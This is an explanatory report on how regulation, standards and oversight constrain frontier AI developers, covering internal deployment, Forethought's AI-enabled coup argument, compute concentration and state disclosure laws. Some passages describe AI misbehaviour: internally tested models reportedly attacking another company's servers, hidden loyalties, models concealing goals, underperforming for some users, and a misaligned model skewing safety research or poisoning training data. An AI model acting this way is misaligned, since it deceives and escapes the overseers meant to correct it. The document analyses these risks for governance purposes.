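# Government Regulation and Technical Standards as Checks on the Power of AI Developers

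## What an external check is, and what it is meant to constrain

Government regulation, technical standards and oversight bodies are the main ways for people outside an AI company to influence what it builds and how it uses it. They matter most for the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. An external check is a person or body outside such a company that can find out what it is doing, challenge it, and stop or penalise it. A newspaper is not an external check, because it can investigate and challenge a company but cannot stop or penalise it. A company's own safety team is not one either, because even if its members have the authority to hold back a release, they answer to the same chief executive as the colleagues who want to go ahead.

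A law that regulates "frontier models" has to define the term. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined a frontier model as a highly capable, broadly trained model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, but they conceded that this was too vague for a regulator to apply. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) instead include any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. California's September 2025 statute, SB 53 (reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as those with yearly revenues above $500 million.

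Computation is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, and so knows in advance whether the law applies. But better data and algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation, as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out. SB 53 allows for this by having a state department review the definitions every year.

### Law, standards and oversight

A law is a rule that the state enforces. For example, since 1966 American law has required carmakers to trace and recall defective cars they have already sold. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, gives this example and surveys fifty older oversight mechanisms.

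A technical standard is a written specification, agreed by a recognised body, of how people should build, test or manage something. Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013), part of the official vocabulary of electrical engineering, adds that the document rests on consensus and is meant for repeated use. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, specifies three kinds of independence: technical, managerial and financial. NASA applies the same principle where a software fault could kill astronauts, by having a separate team with its own managers and budget check the code. A standard compels nobody by itself, but it gains force when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it. SB 53 refers to standards in a limited way, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards.

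Institutional oversight means a standing body with its own staff, access and powers. Bank supervision is the usual model. The supervisor works inside the bank but is paid by the state or from a levy, and has powers ranging from sending a letter of concern to withdrawing the bank's licence. Supervisors mostly use the milder measures, and banks take a letter seriously because they know stronger measures can follow.

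An audit draws on standards and can inform an overseer. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep and secure access to information that the public does not have. Companies already open their books to financial auditors and their products to testing laboratories on confidential terms. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation because a test that shows a model refuses to help with a cyberattack cannot show whether a thief could copy the model, or whether managers overrode a warning last month. An auditor only reports its findings, so somebody else needs the power to act on them.

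Laws, standards and a regulator can all be in place and still fail. Aviation had all three when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, but the regulator let Boeing check much of its own aircraft, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

### Four questions

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a way to tell a working check from a nominal one. On their definition, control exists where identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse the result, and where those people have something to lose if they fail to act. Their definition covers people inside a company too. For an external check, the same test becomes four questions about outsiders:

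1. Can someone outside the company detect a serious problem?
2. Can that person or body challenge the decision behind it?
3. Can they stop the system?
4. Can they reverse the result?

Timing matters for all four, since an intervention counts only while it can still change the outcome. A company that publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies the way a carmaker recalls cars. When a decision cannot be reversed, a check has to come before the company acts.

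Holding a power is not enough either. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them, and had voiced concerns about the bank for years. Detection and challenge were in place, but the regulator never used its strongest power, the stop, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims to have control to supply a named decision-maker, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has tried the stop, they will accept an admission of that.

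They also separate technical control from institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or shut down an AI system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should be done. A stock exchange's circuit breaker combines the two. The exchange's systems can halt trading, and a rule set in advance fixes the price fall that triggers a halt, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. Even a perfect off switch is of little use if the only person allowed to press it would lose a bonus for doing so. Institutional control also depends on technical control, because no regulator can shut down a system that the developer's engineers cannot contain. Laws, standards and oversight bodies mostly provide institutional control.

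Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. The paper presents its older examples as illustrations, without claiming that what suits a bank will suit an AI company. Its test is also demanding, and few single bodies in any industry could pass all of it. A check can still be useful if different bodies supply different parts and those parts connect, as when an auditor finds the problem, a regulator orders a halt, and a court hears the appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the parts do not connect in frontier AI, where companies build the systems and make the decisions, independent evaluators can examine and warn, and governments can regulate only inside their own borders.

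### The decisions at stake

Seven kinds of decision recur in proposals for external checks, roughly in the order in which a company faces them.

- Training: whether to begin a large training run, on what data, and with how much help from earlier models. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an outside supervisor halt any run above a stated amount of computation.
- Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must reach risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases.
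- Release. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). By November, as Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported, staff at both companies feared that some unreleased models were too unsafe to release. Holding a model back protects the public from misuse by strangers, but it also leaves the company as the model's only user.
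- Security. Whoever copies the weights has the model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders.
- Access, meaning who gets to use a powerful model and on what terms. Anthropic restricted the early rollout of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in April 2026. The public had learned of the model sooner than planned, as Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* recounts, because somebody had left draft material on a public setting.
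- Whose instructions the model obeys. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, warn that an employee with the right permissions could turn an internal system towards harmful ends.
- Use by the state. Military and intelligence programmes are the least likely to leave a public record, and SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

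Regulators have concentrated on the later stages of an AI system's life. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a mapping of AI governance documents, which focus mainly on deployment, operation and monitoring. By then, the effects of early design choices have already spread. Kwon and Casper trace this focus to product law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger begins with the sale.

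### A model that nobody outside has used

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes training its newest model in January but does not release it. Staff use it to write code, and it can read only the files they give it. In March the company lets it read the entire codebase. In early May the company also lets it change experimental code and launch training runs. By July it is directing other AI systems and producing training data for its successor. The case raises the question of who must be told about these changes and who can block them.

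Developers ordinarily use models privately for weeks or months before announcing or releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before the public saw it. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. In August 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic was heavily using a model it calls Model 2 for coding, autonomous agent work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains. It also acknowledged that it was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Outsiders know this because Anthropic put it in a risk report.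 Internal use can also harm outsiders. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI models under internal test attacked another company's servers in July 2026.

The example is awkward for regulators because, as Kwon and Casper observe, an internal model can pass from experiment to daily reliance as its uses and permissions gradually widen, with no single moment to trigger a duty. Inconsistent definitions add to the difficulty. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) defines internal deployment as deployment within the company that developed the system, and most later writers use that definition. SB 53, however, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't count as deployment and the statute has to deal with it separately. In Pistillo's reading, it remains an open question whether the EU's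 AI Act covers internal deployment.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find the usual definition too narrow for a different reason. A developer may still be using a model internally to train its successor after customers have gained access to it, and a definition based on exclusive access would miss this. Their definition instead covers any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Under this definition, the duties would continue to apply even if the developer in the example released its model in June.

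The answers to the four questions are uneven here, and detection is poor from the start. A public product draws user complaints, academic studies and scrutiny from rivals whether or not its maker cooperates, while an internal one draws none of these. By contrast, government inspectors work on site at nuclear plants and see monitoring data as it comes in, and the sponsor of a drug trial must submit the protocol before testing begins.

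California does require large developers to send a state office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. If a developer submits them at the end of March and the end of June, the office could learn of the permissions granted in early May about eight weeks late. It would not receive the underlying test results, and the reporting duty gives it no power to forbid the developer from granting the permissions.

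Stopping would be technically easy in March, when it means withdrawing read access, but reversal gets harder every month. Charnock and colleagues write that a misaligned or compromised model with such permissions could skew safety research, plant exploitable flaws in code, or poison the data used to train the next model. By July, the company might have to discard that next model as well.

One remedy is a legal waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 60 to 90 days at first. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the idea and would also require public access to the model throughout the wait, which would give outsiders the signals they now lack.

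People disagree about who should have the power to block AI developers' decisions. Some want a public authority that can forbid or license the most dangerous steps, since they expect self-regulation to fail. Others would start with compulsory disclosure and add stronger powers only as evidence accumulates. Others prefer private auditors working to shared standards, because auditors could learn the technology faster than a ministry. Some lawyers think antitrust, liability and company law already cover much of the problem, if someone would enforce them. Some in the industry trust developers to restrain themselves through their own policies and agreements with one another. Critics of regulation reply that its costs will entrench the largest companies, which will then steer the regulator. Those who fear governments more than companies think state control of frontier AI would be the worst of the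 possible concentrations of power.

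## The argument that unchecked AI developers could gain dangerous power

Some researchers worry that the people who run an AI company could use its systems to gain power that nobody else can contest, even if the systems work exactly as intended. Outsiders might therefore want the power to block an AI developer for this reason, as well as because its systems could malfunction or strangers could misuse them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a detailed case for this worry. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI.

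### People who can refuse

A dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, civil servants to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. Forethought argues that this dependence naturally spreads power through a society. The same dependence also helps explain why mature democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so a plotter can expect little help.

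Executives depend on people as well. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million people to operate. Anyone attempting something on that scale has to persuade a large workforce that the aim is at least tolerable.

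The argument is that AI could remove this need. It has five steps:

1. Taking or keeping great power has always required the cooperation of many people.
2. AI will become able to do those people's work, first in offices and laboratories and later in armies.
3. AI systems will obey whoever controls their training, unless somebody builds them to refuse.
4. A few people in a few organisations will control the most capable systems.
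5. Nobody outside will be able to see what those people are doing, or stop it, in time.

If all five hold, a small group could take power that the rest of society could not win back by striking, resigning or voting.

History supports the claim about cooperation, but the claims about what AI will be able to do and whom it will obey are forecasts. Forethought said in April 2025 that its scenarios required AI much more advanced than any that then existed, able to outperform top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forecasts of when AI might reach that level vary widely, even depending on how the question is worded. In one survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading researchers gave even odds that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about automating all human occupations.

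### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three risk factors, and each takes advantage of a different gap in outside control.

The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. In one of Forethought's examples, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers reject the limits because they would harm productivity. The system will then follow legal but unethical instructions that might have led a human engineer to resign or call a journalist. Nobody in the example is planning a coup, and leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems. It is also hard to specify when a system should disobey, because laws, instructions and moral norms conflict and the system may not know enough to judge whether an order is legal.

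Outsiders often learn of a company's misconduct from insiders, but a workforce of obedient AI systems would not report it. The missing check is an outsider with the right to examine whose orders a company's internal AI systems follow, and to object before the company assigns work to those systems.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its users or its institution while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading developer is most likely to create one, though a senior employee, an official or a foreign government might try. Developers use today's models to help build the next ones, so a hidden loyalty could pass into later models, including some that governments buy, and tests at the time of purchase might come too late.

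Researchers have provided some evidence for this step by building experimental models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. But in April 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought that getting it into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because it took so much technical work. It forecasts that AI will do more of that work, with fewer human colleagues around to notice. Detection methods will improve too, and Forethought doesn't claim to know whether concealment or detection will prevail. The missing check is an independent auditor with access to the model's internal workings, training data and training code. An auditor who can only question the finished model may find nothing, especially if the company has much better AI tools.

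The third factor is exclusive access to decisive capabilities, such as superhuman hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design. One company might pull far ahead of the others, and within that company a few people might have access that their colleagues lack. A chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use of the company's models by citing productivity. As AI takes over research, fewer employees need the best models for their jobs, and company leaders can more easily hide how capable those models are.

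Here the missing check is an outsider who knows what a company's internal models can do and has the authority to intervene. When Forethought wrote, no rule required developers to disclose these capabilities publicly. California has since introduced a reporting duty, which only partly solves the problem.

The three factors can reinforce one another. An openly obedient workforce would make it easier to create hidden loyalties, because nobody in it would object. Exclusive access would make those loyalties harder for others to detect. A secretly loyal model could do its best work for one person while underperforming for everyone else, which would effectively give that person exclusive access to its full capabilities.

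Forethought wants developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, and have security strong enough to stop their own senior executives. It admits that a leader who is seizing power could remove many of these protections. It expects government oversight and technically enforced terms of service to last longer, because a leader cannot remove them unilaterally. This is the strongest reason in the report for putting some controls outside the company.

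### Slower routes to the same place

Power can also build up without a coup. 80,000 Hours describes how a company could become so rich, or so important to what people know, that existing institutions would stop constraining it.

AI companies could gain political power through the economy. Governments look after their citizens partly because healthy, contented citizens work more, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, ministers would have more reason to please the companies than the voters. Elections might continue, but events could move too fast for a vote every few years to matter much. In a more extreme scenario, a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI grows faster than the rest of the world for long enough to own nearly everything. 80,000 Hours calls these scenarios quite speculative, and no company today earns as much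 as 1% of world output.

AI companies could also gain power by controlling information. People may come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, and a company could use AI to lobby each legislator individually. 80,000 Hours considers this the least studied part of its case. In its fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI wins three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees AI, and also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035, executives at Apex and its merger partner have no need to seize the council outright, though they could.

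The scenario is useful because outside checks (an oversight body, a president and presumably a court) formally exist in it. They fail because almost everything they know about the company comes through its own products. An overseer in that position cannot detect a problem, whatever its legal powers.

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) presents a milder version of the worry that doesn't depend on a coup or superhuman AI, and someone can accept it while finding Forethought's argument far-fetched. It argues that the largest technology companies grew up on an open internet, built closed services on top of it, and are now trying to dominate AI through exclusionary practices. Antitrust law exists to deal with that kind of dominance.

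### When AI speeds up AI research

Forethought and 80,000 Hours both claim that one company could leave the others far behind. That claim depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round of improvement.

Suppose two companies progress at the same pace, with one four months ahead. The leader automates its research and starts to move ten times as fast. When the follower reaches the same point four months later, the leader has made forty months of progress at the old pace. The follower then speeds up as well, and on the calendar it is still only four months behind, but the difference in ability is now far larger than before. (The tenfold figure is purely for illustration.)

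The leader could also use that period to make its lead last. Forethought mentions buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and even sabotaging them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a company or country at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, and that in the extreme case almost all global power could end up with a single country, company or person. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" and argues that its holder could forcibly stop every other AI programme.

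Part of the loop already exists, since Anthropic has used its unreleased Model 2 to write code and generate data. The claim that the loop will give one company a large and lasting lead is a forecast, and 80,000 Hours concedes that the effect might be weak, or might fade quickly and let others catch up. The supply of chips could also slow the loop, since even a very clever system needs computers to run its experiments.

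### How concentrated the industry is now

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. This applies to market data, since a company can have a large share of the world's AI chips and still be far from able to defy a government. But the argument that AI developers could gain dangerous power does assume that a few organisations will control the best systems, and that concentration can be measured.

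The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their products. The unit is the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The last column divides each median by 16 million, the central figure for the world's working total in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

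| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Rough share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

On these figures, the five developers together used about 38% of the total. If new chips take six months to enter service rather than three, the world total drops to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to roughly half. In either case, no single developer used much more than a seventh of the total.

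OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's probably grew even faster than OpenAI's. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together start with a fifth of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the world as a whole. They have two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths within five. Epoch AI calls the example naive and doubts that the industry can keep growing at this rate, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

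Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use. In principle an owner could cut off a developer that rents from it, but it would lose a great deal of money. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for data centres belonging to xAI, one of its direct rivals.

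Startup investment was highly concentrated in the first half of 2026 and less so in the third quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half, 43% of startup funding worldwide, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). In the third quarter, AI companies still took 64% of venture funding, but a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Half of all the capital went to companies founded since 2022.

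Business use is also concentrated among a few developers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces.

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), describes AI capabilities coming under the control of fewer and fewer actors. The figures only partly support this. Chip ownership is becoming more concentrated, but investors are funding a growing number of frontier developers, including several in China. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds lively competition among the makers of general-purpose models but lasting structural risks at other levels of the industry.

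### Rivals, free copies and falling prices

Many people think that competition is enough to keep AI developers in check, because a company that abuses its position will lose customers and staff to its rivals, and no company can dominate while others have equally good AI. Forethought agrees that if everyone had the decisive capabilities, different actors could keep each other in check and a takeover would still be hard. The disagreement is about whether access to those capabilities will remain that even.

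Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best evidence that it might. They trailed the best closed models by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, with plans to publish its weights within two weeks. It beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before, in a popular ranking of text models and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies together owned only about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, yet they have not fallen far behind the leading developers.

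Government testers found larger gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models at hacking tasks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking in general. By October, Epoch AI's estimate was six to seven months.

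Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably the better guide, because developers can train on material from public tests, deliberately or not.

Even those results understate the gap that matters to Forethought. CAISI compares released models, but the most capable model at any moment may be one that its developer has not released, as was the case for a time with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Open models also have further to catch up in hacking, which is one of the capabilities that Forethought considers decisive.

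A lag of four to eight months is short by the standards of most industries, and at the current pace of progress it is probably short enough to stop one company from dominating the rest. If AI research sped up tenfold, the same lag might let the leader dominate, for the reason given in the example of the two companies. So the objection from competition and the argument it answers both depend on an uncertain forecast of how much AI research will speed up.

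Matching what the leading AI developers could do a year earlier has become cheap. In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, and in August of that year Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. But staying in front is becoming more expensive. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Forethought compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, an industry in which the initial outlay is enormous and each extra customer costs little to serve. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this could change if developers come to rely less on expensive training and more on computation when the model is used.

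Competitors and open-weight models offer only limited checks on misconduct by an AI developer. A rival can offer customers an alternative, but it has no right to inspect or shut down another company's internal models. Scott (2026), discussing a public letter that presents open weights as a route to competition and independence, notes that people who download a model can run and adapt it but have no say over the data behind it or what the company builds next. According to Forethought, the risk would remain serious even with several equally capable companies, because executives could still exploit their positions within their own companies.

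Spreading the technology widely also has dangers, since users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that one such model, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that concentration could reduce some risks, because a sole developer would face no competitive pressure to skimp on safety and fewer people could misuse dangerous capabilities. It favours sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties, such as legislators and auditors.

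### States still hold the force

AI companies have no armies. Their data centres are also large, fixed and easy to find. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres used 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. A government that believed a company was trying to seize power could arrest its executives and cut off its electricity. This objection is the hardest to overcome with present technology.

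Forethought replies that the state's own forces may change. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, because the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in. If armies replace many of their soldiers with autonomous systems, whoever controls those systems will not need battalions of willing people. Someone might gain control through a badly designed chain of command, a hidden loyalty or a hack. All three routes require the state to have deployed such systems widely first, so governments can protect themselves by buying from several suppliers and making sure that no single person commands enough of the systems to stage a coup. A company might instead build its own force rapidly and secretly, which would not require such deployment, but this route relies on the most speculative assumptions about robots and industrial speed. Officials could also misuse military AI.

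Force matters less on the slower routes to power, since there may never be a moment that calls for it. A government that depends on a company for its tax revenue, security software and economic advice would do itself serious harm by shutting that company down. It might also see no reason to. 80,000 Hours expects people who hold power now, including voters and the press, to fight hard against newcomers, as long as they can tell what is going on.

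## Laws that require disclosure: California, New York and Illinois

Voters, reporters and legislators can resist a company's growing power only if they know what it is doing. Disclosure laws require AI developers to publish or report certain facts but leave decisions about training and release to the developers. California passed the first such law for frontier models in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed.

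### Why start with disclosure

California first considered a stronger measure, SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes, undergo yearly outside audits and keep a way to shut their models down. Eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind it hypothetical, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Several later state bills, including Wiener's next bill, SB 53, emphasized transparency more and liability less, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 drew on the work of an expert group that had recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, according to a California State Senate press release.

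Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that this eases a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public to suffer serious harm if they wait. Disclosure gives legislators evidence for writing better laws later.

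Supporters also doubt that a legislature could write good detailed rules today. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. By August 2026, Anthropic's most concrete tests had stopped registering gains. A law that had prescribed those tests a year earlier would now require companies to run tests that provide little information. Most of the people who could design better tests work for the developers.

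The major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but California's legislature found that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A company that broke a voluntary promise mostly risked bad publicity. If the law requires companies to publish a framework and follow it, the state can penalise a breach, and legislators don't have to decide what the framework should contain.

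### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, so a company can have duties before its model is finished. Most of the duties fall only on large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A young company could therefore spend billions of dollars on training and avoid most of the duties because its revenue was still low.

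The law covers catastrophic risk, defined in the text reproduced by AGORA as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An executive's use of an obedient model to gain power would often fall outside this definition, because a human would be in control throughout.

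SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risk from internal use. The company decides what to say about each subject, and the law doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must stop. Because a company can be penalised for breaking its own framework, it can lower its legal risk by promising little. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

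A company can also change the promises in its framework, which it must review at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, which makes weakened promises harder to hide. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, warned that many developers were quietly backing away from safety commitments, KQED reported.

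A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report no later than the day of release. Smaller developers must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report and the model can appear together, so the public may have no time to object before release.

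Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report needs little more than the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public has no right to see them.

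Large developers must also send the office their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These too are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff with a specific need may read them. SB 53 has a clause on passing incident reports to other parts of government but no such clause for these summaries.

The whistleblower rules protect employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But these rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.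 *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer on another team who noticed such a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

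Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, or $1 million roughly every ten minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a finding that a company had lied about safety could hurt it with customers and investors. But the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a valuable model.

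### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiated amendments had cut these to $1 million and $3 million by the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which closely mirrors California's law and the revised New York act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws set the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026).

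| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
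| Exempts university research | No | Yes | No |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

Illinois differs from California and New York mainly in requiring a third-party audit. Advocates had pushed for one in the two earlier laws, but neither final version included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, sooner than California does. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Illinois shortens the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An Illinois agency may also charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

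As of December 2026, California's law is still the only one of the three in force, so any evidence of how these laws work in practice comes from California.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

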